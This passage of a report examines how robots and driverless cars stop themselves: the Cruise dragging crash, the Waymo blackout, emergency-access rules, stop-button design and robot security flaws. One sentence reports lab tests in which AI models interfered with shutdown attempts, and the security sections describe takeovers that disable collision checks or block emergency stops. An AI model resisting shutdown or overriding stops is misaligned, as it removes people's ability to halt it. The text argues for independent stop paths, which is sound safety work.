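DJI's main reason was that regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight. It added that drones must now broadcast an identity signal, Remote ID, which works like a number plate. Its policy chief, Adam Welsh, argued that this gives authorities the tools to enforce existing rules, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

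In a second statement, DJI described what amounts to a false-trip problem. A pilot could get immediate, automatic approval to fly near an airport, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request and unlock the drone. Public safety agencies on lifesaving missions faced the same delay. DJI's old zones around airports also followed an international template that didn't always match the FAA's map, so pilots were unsure where they could fly.

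Critics questioned the timing. *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (PetaPixel, 2025) noted that DJI faced a possible American ban and that drones were interfering with firefighting around Los Angeles. DJI denied any political motive and said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, though it gave no figures. It also said the system had always been for education, never enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with zones where the drone wouldn't fly.

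The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cited a DJI drone's recent collision with a firefighting aircraft and doubted that all pilots could be trusted to follow the rules. The collision is weak evidence for either side. It happened on 9 January, four days before DJI removed the zones, and the pilot's lawyers later said he had relied on the drone's geofence and that it had failed.

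Remote ID is a weak replacement for a geofence against honest mistakes, because it helps the police find a pilot but doesn't keep a drone out of an aircraft's path. DJI could have kept the enforced zones and dealt with the delays by making unlocking immediate for anyone with FAA approval. No law required it to keep the zones. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill in 2015 to make geofencing compulsory on every drone sold in America, but it stalled (Fortune, 2015).

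### A reliability figure in the law on mines

The law rarely states how reliably a machine must disable itself. One exception is Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996. It requires at least 90 percent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most one mine in 100.

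A mine only has to measure elapsed time, which is far easier than a robot's task of recognising an unfamiliar scene. The protocol also sets no limit on how many mines may stop working too early. A regulator who copied it for robots would need to add a limit on unnecessary shutdowns, or manufacturers could comply with robots that hardly ever run.

### An approved exit state for each trigger

Even a perfect trigger leaves open what the robot should do next. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states, the conditions in which a robot must end up once its permission to act has ended. He points out that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks, for example when a robot is pouring hot water or a two-legged robot is taking a step.

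He also distinguishes lost permission from a fault. A robot that has left its intended setup may be working perfectly, and its next movement may even be safe, but nobody has approved that movement, even if it takes the robot somewhere safer. If a delivery robot is only allowed to work in light rain, driving home through a downpour also breaks the rule, unless someone has approved that drive as the exit.

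A single exit won't suit every trigger, because each trigger leaves the robot with different abilities. DJI's drones fly home when they lose their controller or their battery runs critically low. A drone that has lost its position can't do that, so it might have to land where it is. For the hospital cabinet, the exits might look like this:

| Trigger | What the cabinet can still do | Exit state |
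|---|---|---|
| Radio link lost | Drive, avoid obstacles and follow the map | Parked in the next marked bay |
| Position lost | Detect obstacles and brake | Halted on the spot, with a brake release for staff |
| Tilt too great | Brake, though driving might tip it over | Halted with brakes on until staff arrive |
| Load too heavy | Everything | Still at the loading point |
| Battery too hot | Drive for a short time | Away from patients, with the battery disconnected |
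| Scene unfamiliar | Uncertain | Slowed, then halted beside the wall if no operator responds |

The choice of exit also affects how many false trips people will tolerate. If an unfamiliar scene first makes the cabinet drive at half speed for thirty seconds, ten false trips a day slow it for only five minutes in total, so the hospital has less reason to make the trigger less sensitive. This works only if the cabinet can still stop in time at the lower speed.

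Several triggers can also fire together. *Securing the Interface* (Ladkin, 2009) proposes a "procedural completeness criterion", under which everyone and everything involved in a task needs an explicit procedure for every combination of conditions that can occur. Six triggers can combine in 63 ways. Ranking the most cautious exit first would settle most of them, but not a hot battery together with a lost position, because one exit is to drive away and the other is to stay put. Such gaps are easy to overlook. Ladkin reports that his colleague Bernd Sieker analysed the rules for dispatching trains by spoken messages on some German railways and found situations for which the rules gave no explicit next step.

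An automatic check can also block the safe action. An airliner that landed in Warsaw in 1993 was designed to deploy its spoilers and reverse thrust only once enough weight rested on its wheels. At first there wasn't enough, so neither deployed and the aircraft couldn't brake properly. Ladkin suggests that if the pilots had known this, they could have decided to take off again. People near a stopped robot likewise need to know which trigger stopped it. A nurse who reads "position lost" on the cabinet can release the brakes and push the robot aside, but if the panel shows "battery too hot", she should keep patients away.

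Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. For the cabinet, testers could cut the radio link in a corridor, in a fire doorway and inside a lift. The lift test would probably expose a mistake in the table, because a cabinet behind closed lift doors can't drive to the next marked bay.

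## What happens when a robot stops in the wrong place?

Driverless taxis are the largest public fleet of robots that stop themselves, so most of the evidence about badly placed stops comes from them. A stopped taxi weighs two tonnes and its wheels are locked, so people nearby can't push it aside the way two nurses can push a hospital cabinet once its brakes are off. They can only wait, which is what Brooks complained about.

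### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car can't or shouldn't finish its trip, its software has to bring it to a "minimal risk condition". The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses these cars, defines this in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car may need to reach it because a part has failed or because the car has left its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in. If the software can't do this, the manufacturer must have another way to bring the car to a controlled stop.

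Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" doesn't have to carry the lowest possible risk, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The definition also considers only crashes, so a car blocking the exit of a fire station arguably qualifies, because it is stable, stopped and unlikely to hit anything.

A car that has to stop can stop in its lane or pull over first. Stopping in the lane is quicker and requires less information about the surroundings, but it blocks traffic and another vehicle may run into the car. Pulling over clears the lane, but the software has to detect what is beside, in front of and underneath the car. In a recall filing published by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the driverless-taxi company Cruise said that its cars often pulled over after a collision and sometimes stayed put, depending on what they had hit, where the impact was and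 how severe it seemed.

A simple comparison shows what such a rule has to weigh. Let p be the probability that someone is trapped under or against the car after a collision, and D the harm of driving on in that case. Let q be the probability that another vehicle hits the car if it stays in its lane, and C the harm of that second crash. Leaving everything else aside, pulling over is better only if

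pD < qC.

Suppose one collision in a hundred leaves a person trapped, and dragging that person is ten times as harmful as a typical second crash. Pulling over then makes sense only if the chance of a second crash is above 10 percent. That might be true on a dark motorway, but it is unlikely on a lit city street with a 25 mph limit. If the car may just have hit a pedestrian, the chance that someone is trapped is far higher than one in a hundred, and the car should almost always stay where it is.

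### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Koopman reconstructed Cruise's best-known crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. That is a reason to be cautious about the law firm's account of who knew what, but less so about Exponent's timings.

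On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic made her stop in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the path of the Cruise car.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
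|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a second stop |
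| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Three triggers acted within about six seconds. The one that started the braking had detected only that something was in the road ahead. The software had largely lost track of the woman by then, but it sensibly treated the unknown object as a possible person. The car braked too late and slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking half a second earlier, as she entered the lane, would have avoided hitting her.

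The collision detector then wrongly registered an impact on the side of the car, and the software responded by pulling over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software had also lost track of the woman's location and was wrong about the position of the car, which was already in the lane nearest the kerb. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

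The third trigger limited the harm. The woman's body held the car back, so its left front wheel spun, and the software reacted to the slipping wheel by slowing the car to a stop. By then the car had dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without this stop, it might have gone on for as much as 100 feet. The software still hadn't detected a person, even though a side camera had her legs in view throughout.

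Nobody nearby could have prevented the dragging, because the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. A stop control on the outside of the car might have shortened the seven seconds of dragging, but only if someone had run alongside and reached it. After the car stopped with a wheel on the woman's leg, a bystander trying to help could have injured her further by moving it without looking underneath.

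Koopman proposes that a car that may have hit a person should not move again without at least a remote operator's approval. The car would stop automatically but need permission to pull over. The operator would still need to see under the car or have someone at the scene describe what is there.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had failed to tell officials about the dragging when they met the morning after the collision. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, and recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles in November. NHTSA states that Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars over the air and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December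 2024.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running its driverless taxis in the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

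This time the triggers detected what they were supposed to. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends Waymo a request for confirmation before it crosses. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On that Saturday the requests came faster than Waymo could answer them, so some cars waited in traffic that was already jammed.

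A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 18 requests a minute, but at 24 the backlog grows by four every minute, and after half an hour 120 cars are waiting. The next car that needs help will stand in the junction for about six minutes, even though demand is only 20 percent above capacity.

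The earlier estimates of false trips treated each robot's stops as independent of the others'. But a power cut can stop much of a fleet at once, just when police and remote staff are busiest. Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, published a comment that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard for a company that handles every car separately.

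Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It did not say how many cars got stuck, so nobody outside the company can work out a failure rate.

Other drivers could do little except steer around a stopped taxi. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a public hearing that police officers had to get Waymo cars moved at four or more junctions. They called the company, called a tow truck or moved the cars themselves, all of which took time. One of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

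Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet to give cars information about regional power cuts and let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for responders.

Fewer requests for confirmation will mean fewer stranded cars. Whether the update also makes crossings more dangerous depends on how it works. Telling a car that the whole district has lost power gives it a real reason to treat a dark signal as ordinary. Only making it ask for help less often would hide the danger, as loosening any trigger does. Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a mishandled blackout,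 regulators should require companies to show that they can handle an earthquake.

### Blocked emergency scenes

Firefighters and police had been complaining long before the power cut. Koopman notes that Cruise's relations with San Francisco were tense before the October 2023 crash, especially because its cars interfered with emergency crews. At the hearing on the power cut, Carroll said that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for driverless cars. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, asked Waymo what it was doing about this. A Waymo representative said the company had helped train 1,000 local responders. Mahmood replied that this seemed to mean responders would keep moving the cars, but with better training.

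Waymo told the news site SFGATE that emergency workers had asked for the ability to switch off the driving system and move a car themselves. The company said it didn't want this to become the default and preferred the cars to clear the lane on their own. Both positions are reasonable, because a firefighter whose engine is blocked by a stalled taxi wants to move it at once, but driving it takes time away from fighting the fire.

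The day before the hearing, a Waymo taxi on its way to a passenger stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. Futurism reports that the ambulance had to reverse and take another route. According to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*, a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and got the car moved to a nearby garage. The waiting passenger thought the car had blocked emergency vehicles for a couple of minutes. The city's ambulance service said the officer had followed established procedure and moved the car quickly.

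The car held up an ambulance even though the procedure worked. A couple of minutes is a good response time for a breakdown service, but a delay that long can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding.

*NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that by July 2026 NHTSA had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and was demanding a solution from their makers. In the same week as that report, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) covered a city supervisor's proposal to fine the makers. A fine would give the companies a reason to prevent blockages instead of relying on the fire service to clear them.

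### California's rules on access and clearing an area

California now has detailed requirements, most of which took effect on 1 July 2026. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), gives emergency officials three ways to deal with a driverless car.

The manufacturer must give officials a free emergency telephone line and fit each car with a two-way voice link, and a remote operator must answer either within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. If this rule had been in force during the power cut, the hour on hold would have broken it.

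Police officers and firefighters may also be able to take over the car themselves. If it has an override system, the manufacturer must give them access and train them to use it. The clause on overrides doesn't cover ambulance crews or passers-by, so a paramedic who isn't also a firefighter would have to use the voice link.

Officials can also clear an area by sending the manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies the place. Within two minutes, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars inside the zone must leave and that no others may enter.

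The two-minute deadline applies only to sending the instruction. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records objections that a draft of the rules went further than the statute, and the department then aligned its wording with the law. The instruction is also least useful for the cars that cause most of the trouble. A working taxi can drive away when it receives the instruction, but a taxi that has stopped because its software can't determine how to proceed will probably stay where it is, so officials need the voice link or the override.

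A state bill, SB 1246, would set deadlines for removing the car. California State Assembly's *SB 1246* analyses a version that would require a company to move a car as soon as possible if it was blocking a place such as a junction, cycle lane or fire hydrant. The limit would be 30 minutes if the car needed staff or a tow truck and five minutes if it could still drive, though even five minutes would have been too slow in Austin. The bill would also let more people, including tow operators, use the override.

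Small robots can block people too, and California's rules on cars don't help when they do. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp. The lights were about to change, and she couldn't step around the robot or shove it aside as many pedestrians could have, so she had to force her chair up the kerb beside it. The university paused the robot trial.

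### Crashes, miles and stops that worked

These incidents are few compared with the distance driverless cars have covered. In December 2025, Waymo reported a total of more than 100 million miles. In a study published that year, the company's own researchers compared 56.7 million of those miles with their benchmark for human drivers and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo chose the benchmark, so the comparison is open to dispute, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

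Still, crash rates leave out most of the harm caused by robots that stop in the wrong place. They don't count the ambulance in Austin, which didn't hit anything, or a taxi that blocks a junction for an hour. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that reached a similar conclusion, that the cars may avoid many of the dangers of human driving while creating new ones for cities and emergency crews. Averaging over miles can also mislead, because a power cut that strands cars on one day in a hundred million miles would look negligible, even though it would matter to people who needed an ambulance that day.

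The crash figures also can't isolate the effect of stopping, because replacing a human driver changes many other things, such as the risk of drunk driving. Better evidence comes from ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, which researchers can compare with similar cars that lack it. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, estimated that systems able to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. She found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night. A car that brakes for a pedestrian usually drives on a few seconds later, so her findings support automatic braking more than halting until help arrives.

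Unnecessary braking can cause the kind of collision that braking is supposed to prevent. In August 2024 Cruise recalled software in 1,194 vehicles because it could make a car brake unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist came up behind, according to the recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

The record isn't evidence against self-stopping itself. In the Cruise crash, an earlier stop would have spared the woman the second impact, and a later one cut the dragging short. In between, an automatic movement hurt her. The power cut and the Austin case are evidence against cars that stop and then depend on a distant operator to get them moving again. But moving a stopped machine is safe only if somebody has checked around and under it, which is a strong reason to give people at the scene the control and to train them.

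### Data that could settle it

California has begun to collect much of the missing information. Under the DMV's testing rules, companies with a driverless testing permit must report every month on cars that became immobilised, including how long each car stood there, who or what tried to move it and how it finally left. They must also report whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on railway tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. That last detail would help identify events like the power cut. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to run a commercial service to submit a year of these reports.

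The most useful part would be how long each car stayed stopped. If most blocked ambulances were behind cars that stood for ten minutes or more, faster access to the controls would solve much of the problem, and the cars could keep stopping themselves as they do now. If most were behind cars that moved within two minutes, as in Austin, faster access would help little, and companies would have to make their cars stop less often or in better places.

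The rules also require reports on hard braking, including what the software had detected, how far away it was and how fast the car was closing in. This makes it possible to estimate which stops prevented a crash. For example, a car closing at 8 metres per second on a cyclist 12 metres ahead would have reached her in 1.5 seconds without braking. If the report lists the cause as "no recognized object", the stop was probably a false trip.

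Companies have to report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The street where the Cruise car hit the woman had a limit of 25 mph, so even a perfect stop there would have gone unrecorded. Reporting also starts only 120 days after the rules take effect, in late August 2026 at the earliest, so there are no comparable figures for either of the San Francisco events.

Nobody can judge the immobilisation figures without comparable figures for human drivers. Human drivers also break down, double-park and freeze at dark junctions, and cities seldom record how long they block a fire engine. San Francisco could have its dispatchers log every vehicle that delays an emergency crew, with or without a driver, along with the minutes lost and how the crew got past.

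## Who should be able to stop a robot, and who might abuse it?

A parent in the front row at a robot show would be safer with a stop control that anyone can use. But a teenager could use the same control to strand a delivery robot for fun, and a thief could use it to stop a robot. A password would prevent this misuse, but it would also prevent someone trapped under the robot from stopping it if they didn't know the password. Stanford CIS's *Killing the immortal* quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who calls kill switches a "no-brainer" but says it is unclear whether governments or owners would control them.

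### People already stop robots without a button

If a robot halts for people, anyone can stop it by standing in its way. In July 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The next year two men there kept a Waymo taxi stopped by standing in front of it while they pestered the woman inside for her phone number. Brščić and colleagues reported in 2015 that children in a Japanese shopping mall kept blocking a robot's path and sometimes kicked it, so the team programmed it to head for taller people.

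Leaving off the red button protects a robot from vandals less than it seems to, because they can still stop it in other ways, such as blocking its path. Without the button, someone pinned under the robot may have no way to stop it. The button does make vandalism easier in one respect, because an emergency stop holds until someone resets it, so a vandal can press it and walk away instead of staying to block the robot's path.

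Designers can discourage abuse of the stop button without slowing down anyone in danger. Pressing the button could set off a loud alarm, as pulling a fire alarm does. The robot's location tracker could also stay on after a stop, so a stolen robot would still report its location.

### Why anyone may stop it but not restart it

European law already treats stopping a machine differently from operating it. Under the Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex), using one of a machine's control positions must normally disable the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops. A stop command also has priority over a start command. Makers may reserve some functions for certain categories of operator, but the emergency stop must work in every mode.

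People should need training to restart a robot but not to stop it, because a mistaken start can do far more harm than a mistaken stop. If a visitor stops the hospital's delivery cabinet for no reason, the medicines arrive a few minutes late. If someone restarts it while a porter is freeing his trolley from the door frame, the cabinet could crush him. Checking that nobody is in danger before a restart takes some training.

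A password would also delay the stop. The robot in the earlier example, moving at 1 metre per second, travels 2.2 metres before a button press brings it to rest. If entering a code first took four seconds, the robot would travel 6.2 metres.

This reasoning fails if the stop itself is dangerous. A stranger who cuts the power to a drone above a crowd could hurt more people than the drone would have. An open control is acceptable on such machines only if it makes a drone land under control or a humanoid stop without losing its balance.

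Restricting who can restart a robot can also cause problems. If the only technician with a key has gone home, someone who stops the robot as a prank could leave it blocking a fire door all night. More people should therefore be able to release the brakes and push the robot aside than are able to restart it.

### Who holds the control, and what happens when the link fails

| Arrangement | Who can stop the robot | What happens when the link fails |
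|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | Anyone within reach | A broken wire stops the robot |
| Paired wireless stop | Whoever holds the matching transmitter | The robot stops after a set time |
| Remote operator | Trained staff watching from elsewhere | No command arrives, so the robot must stop itself |
| Maker's cloud service | The maker, or an intruder in its systems | The robot carries on, unless it needs regular permission from the server |
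| Police | Officers, usually through the operator or maker | Officers need a control on the robot itself |

Pairing a transmitter with one robot keeps strangers from driving it. The text on EUR-Lex requires remote-controlled machines to respond only to the intended control units, and each unit to show clearly which machine it controls. Without a clear label, someone in a hall with a dozen identical robots might grab the wrong remote and press a button that does nothing to the robot in front of them.

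These machines must also stop when they receive no valid signal for a set time, so anyone who can jam the radio signal can stop them. Without this rule, a robot could keep moving after its operator had lost control.

For autonomous mobile machines, the Regulation limits a remote supervisor to stopping the machine, starting it or moving it to a safe position. She may do any of these only when she can see the machine and its surroundings, directly or, for example, through a camera. Taken literally, this condition applies even to stopping, so if she relies on a camera and it fails, she would lose the stop control too. The Regulation partly makes up for this by requiring the machine to carry out its safety functions by itself.

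Since 2009, General Motors' OnStar service has been able to slow some stolen cars remotely when police ask. Officers first confirm that they can see the car and that conditions are safe, and then a company adviser gradually reduces the engine's power. Requiring two organisations to agree makes abuse harder, but getting that agreement would take far too long if someone were trapped under a robot.

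### When the maker can switch it off

A company can unintentionally disable robots it has sold. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. It sold Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about 800 dollars and needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. Once the servers were off, Moxie could no longer talk. Embodied released software for running a replacement server at home, but this helped only families who could set one up.

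Deliberate shutdowns can be easier to defend. CNN reported in 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and that someone had locked it remotely by the time it reached Chechnya. But the same lock could also disable the machinery of a farmer who was behind on his payments.

The maker has to decide what the robot does when it can't reach the server. If it keeps working, a thief can defeat the lock by keeping the robot offline. If it stops, a bankruptcy or a server failure disables every robot the company has sold. A reasonable compromise would be to control movement and stopping locally and let the server switch off only extra services, though this gives up some protection against theft.

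### What security researchers found

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed flaws that let outsiders take control of robots already on sale, many of them made by Unitree. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot-security company, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers choose Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The number of flaws found in Unitree's robots therefore doesn't show that other makers' robots are safer.

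Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) covered a hidden way into the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog. The chair of the US House committee on China called it intentional. In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called it a vulnerability and blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a key to an outside cloud service. The company said its newer models were unaffected.

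Some of those newer models had a different flaw. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that someone nearby could take complete control of several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, and that an infected robot could infect others. They had contacted the company in May, and it stopped replying in July. After they published, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

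Unitree also said its robots work offline by default and, when connected, send only basic information to servers in Singapore or the local region, according to Pandaily's *unitree robotics addresses robot security flaw update imminent*. Mayoral-Vilches had found undisclosed data going to servers in China. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), based on a teardown of a G1, found some sophisticated protection but concluded that a humanoid could be used to steal data and attack other systems.

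Attackers can get in through a maker's own remote channel. At a 2025 event of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, three researchers reported that a flaw in a cloud service had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a similar exposure of companion robots. An intruder in the maker's systems might stop all 68,000 with one command, while a vandal who pressed the button on one robot a minute would need 47 days without a break.

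Unitree handled a later report much better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme took control of a G1 from nearby. Laflamme warned that an intruder could turn off the robot's collision detection and other safety checks. Unitree fixed the cloud part of the problem before he published and paid him a reward, and he called the collaboration close to ideal. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed fix for the software on the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that an update released on 1 September is said to block the attack, though Laflamme hadn't checked it.

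The disclosures most relevant to stop controls concern the Vision 60, a Ghost Robotics robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. In *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, warned that an outsider could impersonate the operator's tablet. In a second notice with the same title (2026), INCIBE reported that someone on the robot's internal network could send it commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. Another flaw let an intruder disconnect the operator and keep her from regaining control, so an outsider could stop the robot when its operator could not. INCIBE reported no fix in either notice.

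Industry-wide figures are rough. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a database launched in December 2026 held 255 records of flaws specific to robots, and its compilers found confirmed fixes for 127 of them. Some of the others may have been fixed without public evidence. The compilers judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety.

*SoK* (2025) reviewed 39 attacks and 35 defences. It also assessed three humanoids and found that attackers could combine weaknesses to get past safety functions. Sárosi found that cybersecurity was among the less-studied topics in humanoid safety.

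Makers could at least commit to deadlines for fixing security flaws. UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a goal of releasing a patch within 90 days of confirming a flaw. The flaw that Makris and Finisterre reported to Unitree in May 2025 was still there about four months later.

### The attack on safety controllers in 2017

Intruders have also attacked equipment used only to keep a plant safe. In 2017, intruders planted malicious software, later called Triton, in safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were there to shut down parts of the plant when, for example, the pressure got too high. They were separate from the computers that ran the plant, but the intruders could still reach them over a network.

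The attack was discovered because some controllers detected an error and shut the plant down. The security firm FireEye, which described the attack that December, thought the intruders had probably triggered the shutdown by accident. If they hadn't made that mistake, they might have disabled the protection without anyone noticing until the plant needed it.

The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, said a key switch on the controllers had been left in the position that allows reprogramming. A similar physical lock on a robot's safety controller could prevent remote reprogramming, but only if staff turn the key back after maintenance.

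### Keeping the stop separate from the planning software

The software that plans a robot's actions is often the reason someone needs to stop it. If the stop command has to pass through the same program, one software crash can both send the robot the wrong way and disable the stop button.

Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and an independent stop fails once in 10,000 attempts. Both fail together about once in 10 million hours. If the stop instead runs on the planner's computer, and one dangerous mistake in a hundred also disables it, both fail together about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

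An independent stop path also limits what an intruder can do. In Laflamme's work and in the talk at the Chaos Computer Club, one way into the robot was its conversational AI, which has to accept input from strangers. The AI should not be able to block a stop command. In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to keep such models out of the stop path.

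The stop should have its own wiring and a small controller that the planner can't reprogram. The planner may request a stop through this controller, but it must not be able to block or clear one. The text on EUR-Lex sets similar requirements. A machine must not change its own safety settings while it learns if this could create a hazard, and nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command. Its control system must also withstand foreseeable attacks by third parties.

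Making a stop switch fully independent of the robot's software is straightforward for an arm with brakes, but not for a humanoid, which needs its balancing program to stop safely. Laflamme gained control of the computer that runs the G1's movement. An intruder with the same access could presumably make the robot ignore a stop command, even in a cell like the one Ding and colleagues built, though nobody has reported testing this.

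Designers can still separate balancing from planning. A dedicated computer could keep the robot upright and accept only a few simple commands from the planner, such as a direction and a speed. It would receive the stop command directly, so the robot could stop and stay standing even if the planner had crashed or an intruder had taken it over.

### Counting justified, mistaken and malicious stops

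Nobody has published comparable rates of justified, mistaken and malicious stops for these arrangements. The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to record data about their safety decisions, but only so that manufacturers can prove compliance when an authority asks. Companies could calculate the missing rates from the logs of button presses and working hours that accident investigators need, if they also recorded the apparent reason for each stop and had an outsider check a sample against video.

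Suppose robots with public buttons have 40 malicious, 15 mistaken and one justified stop per 10,000 hours, while robots that only staff can stop have 2 malicious, 10 mistaken and 0.2 justified. If each malicious or mistaken stop loses ten minutes of work, the public button adds about seven lost hours and 0.8 justified stops per 10,000 hours. That is probably a good trade for a hospital cabinet robot, but it could be a bad one for a humanoid that might fall each time it is stopped.

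The logs would also need to include times when someone wanted to stop the robot but couldn't. A locked control doesn't record a visitor's attempt to use it, so investigators would have to look for collisions and for people shouting at the robot or grabbing it.

A hospital group could run a trial with forty identical cabinets, half with public buttons and half with buttons that need a staff card. All would keep their automatic stops. Each group would log about 43,000 hours by running twelve hours a day for six months. At the rates above, there would be roughly 170 malicious stops in the public-button group and 9 in the staff-card group, a clear difference. But there would be only about four justified stops in the first group and one in the second, too few to tell the two designs apart, so several companies would have to pool their records.
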